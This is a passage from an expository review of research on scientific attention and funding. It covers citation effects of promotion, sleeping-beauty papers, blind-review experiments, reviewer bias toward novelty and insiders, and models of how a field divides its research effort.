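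The same doubt applies to other early signs of popularity. According to *GitScholar* (2026), reactions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, predict an AI paper's later citations about as well as its authors' reputations do. These reactions may therefore help people find promising work, but they don't show that attention causes success.

Trials in other fields have found much smaller effects. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial by 11 life scientists with an average of about 15,000 Twitter followers each. Each month, they took five new papers from a journal, tweeted one at random and kept the other four as controls, until they had tweeted 110 papers. Readers downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet. After three years, the tweeted papers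 had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, but either difference could be due to chance. The paper also reviews four earlier trials.

| Papers in the trial | Promotion | Effect on citations |
|---|---|---|
| 130 in public health | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | No clear effect |
| 694 on heart disease | Tweets and a day of free access | 12% more, but uncertain after reanalysis |
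| Heart and chest surgery | Tweets from 13 accounts | Large gain, but an outside reanalysis found none |
| 48 on headache | Press releases, graphics and several websites | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database |
| 550 in life sciences (Branch and colleagues) | One tweet from a well-followed scientist | 7% to 12% more, could be chance |

These trials do not rule out an effect of promotion. Branch and colleagues calculate that they would have needed to tweet 330 to 770 papers to detect effects of the size they saw. Their trial would probably have missed an effect as small as the roughly 7% increase in citations caused by the early death of an eminent scientist.

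Chan, Önder and colleagues (2023), in *Twitter and citations*, reached a more positive result without a trial. They studied VoxEU, a site where economists write columns about their research. The day a column appears may affect how many people tweet about it, but should not affect the quality of the research. Using differences in timing, they estimate that being tweeted about at least once raises citations to the research by 16% to 25%. However, publishing a column at the weekend rather than on a weekday changed the chance of a tweet by only a few percentage points, and both estimates fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

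A single tweet therefore probably raises citations by a modest amount at most. The much larger citation gaps for AK and Komatsuzaki are likely partly due to their choice of papers, although an account that much of a field reads every day may also have more influence than a biologist's occasional tweet.

### What the growth of a topic can show

Advocates of a research agenda usually want a whole topic to grow, which citations to single papers only partly measure. Huang examined 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. He used software to sort two-thirds of them into 113 topics and looked for "topic initiators", papers that came just before a topic grew rapidly. A paper qualifies if its topic's average share of submissions over the next three years is at least twice the topic's average over the previous two. For example, a paper would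 qualify if its topic's average share tripled from 0.5% to 1.5%.

Huang classified 3,063 papers as topic initiators. Their topics grew 7.55 times as much as those of other papers from the same years, or 6.31 times as much when he compared papers with similar citation counts. These figures are weak evidence that a few papers can start a trend. A paper qualifies only if its topic grew, so the figures mostly follow from the definition. Qualifying also depends only on a paper's topic and year, so every paper submitted on a growing topic in the same year counts as an initiator, whether or not anyone read it.

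The data also don't show what advocates did, because Huang did not analyse who wrote the papers or who promoted them. A topic might grow because of a persuasive researcher, a striking result, a free piece of software or a company's money. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know when people gave talks, taught courses and hired staff, and to find topics that nobody promoted but whose early results were equally good.

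Topic data are more useful for showing where reviewers' opinions and later influence differ. Huang measured a paper's influence by how far later papers building on it moved away from the research it drew on. Papers on fashionable topics, such as generating video from text, had higher review scores than their later influence would suggest. Papers on some less fashionable topics had lower scores than their influence would suggest, including those on safe reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error while trying to avoid dangerous behaviour. However, the measure counts only citations between ICLR papers, and it gives low influence scores to important work that improves an existing method without changing its direction.

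### Papers that sleep for decades

Some papers attract almost no attention for years and then become famous. Researchers call them sleeping beauties, a term van Raan introduced in 2004. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) attributes their awakening to a "prince". Earlier studies set arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper had to go largely unnoticed and how many citations it then had to receive. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced these thresholds with a single score, the beauty coefficient *B*.

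To calculate it, one plots a paper's citations for each year and draws a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. A sleeping beauty stays far below this line until shortly before its peak. For each year, one takes the gap between the line and the actual citations and divides it by the number of citations that year, or by 1 if there were none. *B* is the sum of the results:

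B = sum, from year 0 to the peak year, of (line − citations) / max(1, citations)

Suppose that a paper receives three citations in its first five calendar years and then 20 in the next:

| Years since publication | Citations | Line | Added to *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

This paper has a *B* of 30. If its citations had risen in a straight line, *B* would be 0. If it had received no citations for ten years and then 20 in year 10, *B* would be 90. The score is therefore higher when a paper goes longer with few citations and when the later rise is larger.

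Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22 million papers and found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption (the way molecules stick to surfaces), whose citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Extreme cases are rare. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), which does use fixed limits to define a sleeping beauty, found that a medical paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in 1,000 chance of becoming one.

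Some neglected papers gain attention because somebody promotes them. Eugene Garfield's 1955 paper proposing an index of scientific citations was rarely cited for almost 50 years, and his own later articles helped to revive interest in it. Other papers need no champion once another field has a use for them. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A 1977 study of a small social network, for instance, became famous when researchers used its data to test methods for finding communities in networks.

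Papers by famous authors can also go largely unnoticed for decades. Citations of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on whether quantum mechanics is complete did not take off until 1994, by Ke and colleagues' measure. They also found that physics papers on the same topic tended to be little cited over the same period and then gain citations at around the same time, and suggest that a topic can be premature whoever introduces it.

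### Missing evidence and missing machines

Scientists at first rejected the idea of continental drift and later accepted it. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined, partly because their coastlines and geology matched. Bornmann and Marx (2011), in *The Anna Karenina principle*, point out that he could not plausibly explain what moved the continents. His 1915 book soon drew mostly critical responses, so the idea had a committed advocate and attracted attention.

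The missing evidence began to arrive decades later, in the mid-1950s, when researchers found signs of drift in the magnetism of rocks. In the early 1960s, Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that slow currents in the hot rock below the sea floor could move it. Researchers then found that the edges of the supposed plates matched known earthquake zones. More lectures by Wegener in 1920 would probably have achieved little, but better ways to measure the sea floor might have settled the question sooner.

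Bornmann and Marx argue that a scientific breakthrough happens only when many conditions are met at once, including solid evidence, independent confirmation, suitable instruments, clear language and well-connected supporters. They illustrate this with three famous cases but do not test it. Their argument is still a useful warning against assuming that a neglected idea needs only an advocate.

In computer science, a research idea may win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this "the hardware lottery". Deep learning, for example, benefited when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips. Hooker warns that chips designed for particular tasks make it more expensive to pursue anything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current AI. As chipmakers optimise their products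 for Transformers, the design behind most large language models, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which gradually refines a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. Nobody yet knows whether those alternatives would be better.

Hooker notes that unsuitable hardware has also made good ideas look like failures. A funder that tests a neglected agenda on standard hardware could therefore wrongly reject it for the same reason others did.

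### The ideas that nobody rescued

Sleeping beauties show that good work can go unnoticed for decades, but not how often this happens. Ten known cases could mean that scientists overlooked 10 good ideas and later discovered all of them, or that they overlooked 1,000 and later discovered only 10.

Most of the studies of how ideas spread have survivorship bias, because they miss ideas that didn't spread. Morgan and colleagues traced only topics that many departments had adopted. Ke and colleagues left out papers that nobody had cited, which made up more than a third of the 35 million in their largest database. Their beauty score, which measures delayed recognition, is low for a paper that hasn't yet been recognized, so it can't identify such a paper until its citations rise.

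Survivorship bias also makes it hard to tell how much advocates contribute. Bornmann and Marx quote the marketing researcher Steven Shugan's warning that if all survivors share a feature, studying only survivors cannot show how much it matters. Thousands of failed ideas may have had stubborn supporters too, so we could not judge how much supporters help from famous breakthroughs alone, even if every one of them had such a supporter.

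The ICLR submissions include some of the failures. The conference rejected 24,900 papers between 2017 and 2025, and Huang found only 29% of them elsewhere, though he may have missed some whose titles had changed. Those that reappeared redirected research about as much as the accepted papers. But authors are more likely to persist with a rejected paper if they believe in it or if colleagues encourage them, so the papers he couldn't find may have been worse, or may have had less determined authors. To find out, somebody would have to judge the ideas in a sample of the missing papers afresh.

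## Studies of reviewers: names, novelty and inside knowledge

A reviewer may respond to an idea itself, to the person who proposed it or to what other people seem to think of it. Hiring and citation records reflect a mixture of these influences. Experimenters can separate them by showing different people the same work with a different name or level of popularity attached.

### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

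The simplest case is the MusicLab experiment, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants were placed in one of eight groups, or "worlds", which each started with no downloads, and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The rest saw no download counts, and the researchers used a song's popularity among them to measure its quality.

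Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. The gap grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song does equally well and near 1 when a few songs get almost all the downloads, was 0.20 among independent listeners and 0.51 in the worlds. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. Cornell Alumni Magazine's *its complicated* quotes Watts's example of a song that came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere.

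*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data, separating the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. Popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. When a simulated world ran for 100,000 listens instead of about 2,500, downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens because better songs drew a larger share of the listens. Separate worlds still ended up with different hits.

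The rise in citations to obscure papers after their authors died fits the idea that advocates matter partly because they get ideas read. A funder could address that part of the problem by reading more widely. But research proposals are harder to judge than songs. A reviewer can finish a proposal and still not know whether the idea will work, which leaves more room for the author's name to affect the verdict.

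### What happens when reviewers see a name

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published experiments in working review systems at journals, conferences and funders. About 18 of them concern blinding, which usually means hiding from reviewers who wrote the work. Boudreau concludes that authors' identities clearly affect what reviewers do, though the size and direction of the effect vary.

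The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, randomly split their reviewers into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and institutions. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin report in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) that reviewers who could see names volunteered to review 22% fewer papers and, when choosing, favoured those from leading universities and companies. Seeing the names also multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. If a paper had a 40% chance of a positive review without names, these multipliers would raise it to about 52%, 51% and 58% respectively.

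Reviewers helped to choose which papers they reviewed, so some of this difference may have arisen because those who could see names volunteered for papers by people whose earlier work they liked. *The role of author identities in peer review* also cites published concerns about the experiment's design and statistical methods.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided most of these problems by using a single paper. That paper was by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. The researchers invited about 3,300 people to review it for a finance journal and named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. The table combines their results with figures from Boudreau and from *Pandora's Box*, a commentary that describes the experiment.

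| Author shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 38.5% | 23% | 59% |
| Nobody | 30.7% | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 28.5% | 65% | 10% |

People who agreed to review because they saw Smith's name might have been admirers, so the researchers randomly assigned the three versions among people who had accepted an invitation with no name on it. Compared with reviewers who saw no name, those who saw Smith's judged the paper more favorably and those who saw Inoua's judged it less favorably. The two men had written it together, so reviewers who saw only one name had incomplete information about who was responsible for the work. However, this is one paper, and few co-authors differ so much in fame. The smaller effects at WSDM are probably a better guide to ordinary differences in reputation.

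Prestige also seems to affect who wins grants. The Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation supports young scientists who "do not yet have the clout to receive major federal research grants". In 2020 it began telling applicants to leave their names and institutions out of the short proposal that reviewers read first. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* compares the awards before and after this change. The share won by the 25 most prestigious institutions fell from about 75% to 45%. The success rate of applicants from institutions ranked 26th to 50th rose from about a quarter of the average to about nine-tenths of it. Applicants from institutions ranked 51st to 96th did no better than before.

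The foundation makes only about ten awards a year, so a few decisions could shift these percentages a lot. At the first stage, where the numbers are larger, the change was in the same direction but smaller. Applicants from the top ten institutions had been 1.6 times as likely as average to reach the second stage, and afterwards they were 1.2 times as likely. This was also not a randomised trial. The foundation appointed new reviewers every year, received fewer applications during the pandemic and told reviewers that it was checking for prestige bias.

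Other experiments had mixed results. At the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s, hiding authors' names cut the acceptance rate from 14.1% to 10.6%. The rate fell most for authors at middling and near-top universities and changed little for those at the top five departments. At the *British Medical Journal*, by contrast, reviewers who did not see names were less likely to recommend rejection. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports little sign of prestige bias when researchers in several disciplines rated abstracts.

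*The present and future of peer review* points out that even a small bias at journals and conferences could matter if researchers meet it repeatedly. If an unknown researcher's chances are a tenth lower at each of four stages, the chance of passing all four is about a third lower. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found that first-time contributors had a smaller share of papers at conferences where reviewers could see names. But newcomers may also choose to submit to conferences that hide names.

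### Whether a name makes reviewers more accurate

Favouring well-known authors is not necessarily a mistake. When reviewers cannot tell whether a method will work, they may reasonably give some weight to the success of its author's last three methods. Boudreau points out that most of these experiments cannot distinguish sensible inference from favouritism, because they lack a separate measure of how good the work is.

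In an experiment, editors at the *British Medical Journal* inserted eight errors into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Reviewers mentioned about two of the errors on average, whether or not they could see the authors' names. Knowing who wrote the paper did not help them spot errors, though that is only part of judging research.

Pleskac and colleagues (2025) ran a broader experiment, described in detail by Boudreau, at a conference on judgment and decision making. Reviewers rated 530 short abstracts. Each went to at least three reviewers who could see the authors' names and three who could not. When reviewers could see names, abstracts with more senior co-authors scored higher, by 0.19 standard deviations for each step in average rank. Abstracts with an Asian first author scored 0.17 standard deviations lower. Observers then attended all 108 accepted talks, judged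 their quality, and counted audience members and questions.

Neither set of scores predicted any of these outcomes. Both sets predicted, with some success, the quality of posters and which submissions would eventually reach a journal, but neither did better than the other. Seniority therefore raised scores without visibly improving their accuracy. The test might have missed a small improvement, because there were few accepted talks and all of them had scored well.

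Chance mattered more than names. The two groups of reviewers' average scores had a correlation of 0.54, and one group would have accepted fewer than half of the talks that the other would have accepted. Reviewers who had the same information disagreed about as much. An applicant who loses to a more famous rival may have lost because they were assigned less sympathetic reviewers.

### Novel ideas and disputed ones

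Reviewers who ignore names may still be hard on unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in a large university's competition for early-stage research ideas on hormone-related disease. They hid applicants' identities and assigned reviewers at random from a broad pool of medical researchers. They measured each proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its standard subject keywords that had never appeared together in earlier biomedical papers.

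Scores rose slightly with a little novelty and then fell sharply for the most novel proposals. In a later account, Boudreau stresses that this pattern does not prove a bias against novelty. Although the researchers could assign reviewers at random, they could not vary a proposal's novelty, so highly novel proposals might have been worse on average. Some combinations of topics are rare because they make little sense.

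There is also evidence against a general penalty for novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?* examined submissions to 49 journals and found no strong link between novelty and reviewers' recommendations. In physics, reviewers preferred papers that were novel in some respects and conventional in others. More novel papers also received slightly more citations in their first year. Finished papers come with results, whereas reviewers of an early proposal have to imagine them. Novelty may therefore count against an idea mainly before anyone has tested it, which is when research agendas usually need money.

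Funders can add a penalty of their own when they combine reviewers' scores. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks proposals largely by their average score, which favours those that nobody dislikes. Imagine two proposals scored by five reviewers, with 9 as the best mark:

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7.2 | 0.16 |
| Disputed | 9, 9, 9, 4, 4 | 7.0 | 6 |

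An average-based rule funds the safe proposal, although three of the five reviewers gave the other one top marks.

In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants whether they would follow this rule. Participants read real project summaries with invented sets of review scores and ranked the projects for funding. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower for each extra point of variance. At that rate, the disagreement about the second proposal is worth about 0.6 points, enough to put it ahead. Carson and colleagues also applied the preferences of the scientists closest to each topic to earlier sets of scores, which changed about 10% of funding decisions.

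These results show what scientists would choose. Carson and colleagues could not test whether disputed projects turn out better, because the NIH does not release individual reviewers' scores. Reviewers may also disagree because a proposal is unclear, or because two of them have noticed a fatal flaw. Still, the results suggest a simple check for any funder that averages scores, which is to look again at proposals that at least one reviewer rated very highly. When Carson and colleagues cut participants' budgets, the participants tended to drop the disputed projects first.

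### What insiders know

The scientists who knew a topic best were the most willing to back disputed proposals. An agenda's advocates are usually insiders too, so a funder has to decide whether to listen to them or guard against them.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers close to an applicant's work were biased in its favour but also better informed about its quality. Li concludes that the benefits of their expertise tended to outweigh the harm from their bias.

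An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good, and an outsider approves half of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones. The outsider approves 34 proposals, of which 10 (29%) are good. An insider who likes the field approves 80% of the good ones and 40% of the poor ones. That makes 48 proposals, of which 16 (33%) are good. The insider is too generous to poor proposals but still gives the funder better advice. If the insider approved 60% of the poor proposals, only 25% of the approved proposals would be good, and the outsider's advice would be better.

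In the competition for ideas on hormone-related disease, reviewers whose own publications were closest to a proposal scored it almost a full point lower than the most distant reviewers did. That gap is large, given that scores for the same proposal typically varied by 1.7 points. Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more flaws. The reviewers also did not know whose proposals they were reading, which may explain why familiarity made them harsher, whereas Li found favouritism. A funder that mixes close and distant reviewers should therefore check who scored each proposal, or a proposal could lose because it happened to draw more close experts.

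Authors know their work better than anyone, but they also have the strongest motive to exaggerate its quality. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked authors with several submissions to ICML 2023, a major machine learning conference, to rank them by quality just after the submission deadline. Ranking limited exaggeration because authors could not put every paper first. The researchers then counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of the papers. They compared the citations of each author's top and bottom papers, first using the author's own ranking and then using the reviewers' final scores.

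| Average citations | Author's favourite | Author's least favourite | Reviewers' highest-scored | Reviewers' lowest-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Authors' favourites among their own submissions received about twice as many citations as their least favourites. The citation gaps between papers with high and low review scores were smaller and could be due to chance. The most-cited paper in the sample, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, but reviewers scored it below the same authors' other submissions.

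Su and colleagues also report that 17 of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations had been ranked first by at least one of their own authors. Chance could explain part of this, because an author with two submissions must rank one of them first, and a paper with several authors can be ranked first by any of them.

A more serious problem is that citations partly measure promotion. Authors presumably give more talks about their favourite paper and recommend it to more colleagues, so their rankings may predict which papers they will promote. Su and colleagues checked that early posting online and self-citation did not explain the result, but those checks would not detect the effect of talks and recommendations. Each author also ranks only their own papers, so the rankings could help a funder choose among one advocate's ideas, but not between that advocate's best idea and a stranger's.

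### Better at filtering than at ranking

Boudreau's synthesis gives funders little hope of training reviewers out of being swayed by names or wary of novelty. Many experiments changed how reviewers behaved but had little effect on what they concluded. At one economics journal, shorter deadlines and cash payments cut reviewing time by 25% to 30% without measurably changing recommendations. At a medical journal, some new reviewers had an experienced mentor for their first three reviews. Editors rated their later reviews 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for new reviewers without a mentor. Choosing different reviewers had a much larger effect than trying to improve the same ones.

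Boudreau also concludes that peer review is better at filtering out weak work than at ranking good work. In the conference experiment by Pleskac and colleagues, the two groups of reviewers agreed more about low-rated abstracts (a correlation of 0.45) than about high-rated ones (0.19). Reviewers at an emergency medicine journal missed most of the errors in a deliberately flawed manuscript, but only 15 of 203 recommended accepting it.

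This is good evidence that reviewers catch bad work, but a funder looking for neglected agendas also needs to know how often they turn away good work. In a well-known study that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, with invented authors at invented institutions. The journals recognised three as resubmissions and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. Nobody resubmitted the papers under their original names for comparison, so the rejections might reflect the loss of prestige or just different reviewers. Either explanation would make a single rejection weak evidence that an idea is bad.

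A funder can reasonably use reviewers to remove proposals that make no sense, but should not put much faith in reviewers' exact ranking of the rest. For this reason, some funders have chosen among these remaining proposals by lottery.

### How much of an advocate's influence to remove

An advocate can get an idea read, lend it their reputation and explain things an outsider would miss. When a funder decides which proposals deserve a closer look, it should try to remove most of the first two advantages and keep the third. No experiment described here found that reviewers judged more accurately when they knew who the author was, and the Beckman Foundation's awards suggest that hiding names on a first reading can change who wins. The applicants' record becomes relevant after that stage, because the funder also has to decide whether they can carry out the work.

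Insiders are the people most likely to know whether an idea is good, so asking them for judgments that are hard to exaggerate makes more sense than excluding them. A funder could ask an advocate to rank several ideas, including some the advocate does not work on, or to explain which result would change their mind. It could also record what each insider recommended and how those projects turned out, and give less weight to the advice of people who like everything in their own field.

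Hiding names has limits, particularly in a small field. Referees at the *American Economic Review* correctly guessed the author of 46% of the papers they received without names, and reviewers who know most of a funder's applicants would probably guess correctly more often. Blind review may give an unknown applicant a fairer chance against a famous one, but it cannot help a research agenda if nobody has submitted a proposal for it.

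## Models of how a field should divide its effort

Experiments on reviewers show that a well-known name can change a single verdict, but they don't measure how much a whole field loses when many verdicts are swayed in the same direction. Nobody can measure that loss directly, because nobody knows the true merit of unfunded agendas. A small model can show how the loss grows as advocacy becomes more influential. Philosophers of science have built more elaborate models for the related question of how many people should work on each approach when everyone already agrees which one looks best.

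### When appeal is merit plus advocacy

Suppose that a funder ranks agendas by their appeal, and that

appeal = merit + advocacy

Merit is how good an agenda is, advocacy is how effectively its supporters promote it, and appeal is the sum of the two. If merit and advocacy are independent and follow bell curves with the same variance *v*, the variance of appeal is 2*v*. The covariance of appeal and merit is *v*, because advocacy contributes nothing to it. The correlation between appeal and merit is therefore *v* / √(*v* × 2*v*), which is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

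That sounds high. But if the funder picks the top tenth of agendas by appeal, it will find only about 47% of the top tenth by merit. The result depends on how much advocacy varies between agendas, measured here by its standard deviation:

| Variation in advocacy, compared with merit | Correlation between appeal and merit | Share of the best tenth that the funder finds |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.89 | 68% |
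| The same | 0.71 | 47% |
| Twice as much | 0.45 | 29% |

Picking at random would find 10% of the best agendas, so appeal is a useful guide even in the last row. In the middle row, the chosen agendas average 1.24 standard deviations better than a typical agenda, compared with 1.75 if the funder could see merit directly. The funder in the middle row would be fairly happy with its grants and have no obvious sign that it had missed half of the best agendas.

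These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how much advocacy varies. Merit and advocacy may also be correlated. If good agendas attract better advocates, so that this correlation is 0.5, the correlation between appeal and merit rises from 0.71 to 0.87. If people instead promote weak agendas harder to compensate, so that merit and advocacy have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between appeal and merit falls from 0.71 to 0.5.

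The model also assumes that a funder should simply back the agendas with the most merit. That might be a mistake even for a funder who could judge merit perfectly.

### Why some people should work on the second-best approach

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a "very important molecule". They can study X-ray photographs of it, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees the X-ray method is more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly chooses it. If that method fails, nobody finds the structure.

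The chemists' mistake is to ignore what their colleagues are doing. The fiftieth person to take up a method usually adds less than the first. In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* is how much difference each person makes. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the two methods can work, so their chances add up. If there are *N* chemists, the best number to put on the first method is

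*n* = (*kN* + ln *p₁* − ln *p₂*) / 2*k*

Suppose there are 100 chemists, *k* is 0.05, and *p* is 50% for the X-ray method and 30% for model building. By this formula, 55 chemists should use X-rays and 45 should build models. Their combined chance of finding the structure is about 74%, compared with just under 50% if all 100 use X-rays. With only ten chemists, however, all ten should use X-rays. A field therefore has more reason to divide its effort as it grows, when its approaches are similarly promising, or when adding people to an approach quickly raises its chance of success.

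Dividing effort can be a worse choice when a field needs an answer soon. Kitcher also considers a field with two rival theories, one of which is true. When everyone works on the more likely theory, the field gains a lot if that theory is true and loses as much if it is false. When people work on both, they may eventually settle the question, but the field gains less because half of the work went into a false theory. Suppose the theories have a 55% and a 45% chance of being true, and settling the question is worth half as much as backing the true theory from the start. Dividing is then better if a true theory has more than a 20% chance of overcoming its current problems. The threshold is higher if delay makes settling the question worth less than half as much.

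Stubborn advocates can keep a field divided between rival theories. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, after most chemists had given it up. Alexander du Toit kept developing Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists believed they had shown that no force could move a continent. Kitcher thinks both fields were better off for having a few such people, even if it was unreasonable for each of them to persist. Their colleagues could not be certain at the time that Priestley was wrong and du Toit was right.

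### Credit as a reason to spread out

Ambition can have the same effect as stubbornness. Kitcher imagines a second group of chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and assumes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. In the example above, if all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has about a 0.5% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model building has a 1.5% chance. Chemists keep gaining by switching until 66 are using X-rays and 34 are building models. The group then has a 73% chance of success, which is almost as high as under the ideal division and much higher than if they had all chosen the best method out of devotion to the truth.

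*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) applies similar reasoning to science's custom of giving the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close others came. Strevens explains this priority rule as a way to allocate effort among research programmes so that society benefits most. Society usually gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, which helps justify the rule even though it seems harsh on the runners-up.

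Credit works less well when an approach needs many people before it produces anything. Suppose each of the two methods starts slowly and reaches its full potential with 30 people. The field could have an 80% chance of success by putting at least 30 on each. But if everyone is using X-rays, the first chemist to leave would cut their own chance of the prize from 0.5% to 0.1%, so nobody leaves. If ten left together, each would have a chance of nearly 0.8%. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once.

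An advocate who recruits colleagues to a new agenda plays the same role, as does a funder who pays for a team instead of a single researcher. Advocacy is therefore valuable even when it gives researchers no new information. Without an advocate, an agenda that starts slowly could remain empty even if everyone privately agreed that it deserved more people, because no one would want to go first.

The argument that credit divides effort well has several weak points. Kitcher assumes that prize-seekers know each method's chances and how many people are using it, which he admits is an idealisation. Romero (2017) objects that Kitcher and Strevens implicitly assume that findings replicate, even though rewarding only the first result discourages researchers from checking it. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, argue that who gets the credit also depends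 on how news spreads through a community, which can put marginalised researchers at a disadvantage. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that institutions inside and outside science affect how people divide their effort, so a good division depends on more than individual incentives.

However, Kleinberg and Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that a community can produce more in total when some questions or researchers get more credit than they deserve. A fashionable topic's inflated prestige may therefore draw people towards work they would otherwise avoid.

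A more basic problem for unadvocated agendas is that Kitcher's chemists begin with a complete list of methods. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes models that drop this assumption and treat possible approaches as points on a landscape whose heights scientists learn only by exploring it. In *Better than Best*, Wu simulated groups solving a problem together and found that they could do better if, instead of always copying the best known solution, each member picked at random among the solutions better than their own. Picking at random kept more approaches in use.

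### How a field can agree too soon

People usually learn how promising an approach is by trying it, and they may stop trying too early. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied this danger with a model borrowed from two economists. Imagine a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. They know that drug A works half the time. Drug B works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and they don't know which. In each round of the simulation:

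1. Each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they currently think is better.
2. Each doctor sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
3. Everyone revises their confidence in drug B using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

Results from drug A provide no evidence about drug B. If everyone comes to prefer A, no one gathers more evidence about B, so a group that wrongly prefers A can never correct its mistake.

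In Zollman's simulations, drug B was only slightly better than drug A, with a success rate of 50.1%. Suppose a doctor is 51% confident that B is better and sees it work for 490 of 1,000 patients. A result at least that bad would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, but it lowers the doctor's confidence to 49%, so they switch to A. Any colleague who was equally confident and saw only the same figures would switch too.

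Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone's results with rings in which each person saw only two neighbours' results. The rings took longer to agree but were more often right. An unlucky result spread more slowly around a ring, so somebody was more likely to still be testing drug B when better results came in.

In a more sophisticated version of the model in 2010, Zollman found that strong convictions can give the same protection. A doctor who is hard to persuade keeps testing drug B through a run of bad luck, and the others can learn from the results. The group needs a period of disagreement that eventually ends. When Zollman combined strong convictions with poor communication, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

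A stubborn advocate can therefore help a field even when the stubbornness is a fault in the individual, but only if the advocate keeps producing evidence that others can see. The effect also depends on which agenda the advocate supports. Zollman's simulated researchers get their initial convictions at random, so neither option starts with an organised following. In a real field, the most determined advocates may be the leaders of an established agenda, with students, grants and a reputation to protect. The arrival of newcomers in biomedical subfields after a star's death suggests that such leaders can reduce exploration. A stubborn defender of a minority agenda is more likely to increase it.

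### Whether researchers should communicate less

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with other parameter values and found that poor communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the options are almost equally good, the group is small, and each person collects little data per round. It would therefore be rash to conclude from Zollman's rings that scientists should share fewer results.

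For groups of six, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when drug B's success rate rose from 50.1% to 51%, and to practically nothing at 53%, because misleading results become rare. A batch of 1,000 patients will point in the right direction only about 51% of the time if drug B's success rate is 50.1%, compared with about 97% of the time if it is 53%.

In larger groups, the ring was slightly more accurate but much slower. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, Rosenstock and colleagues found that fully connected groups reached the right answer in 99.12% of simulations and rings in all of them. The connected groups took 20 rounds on average, and the rings took 1,977.

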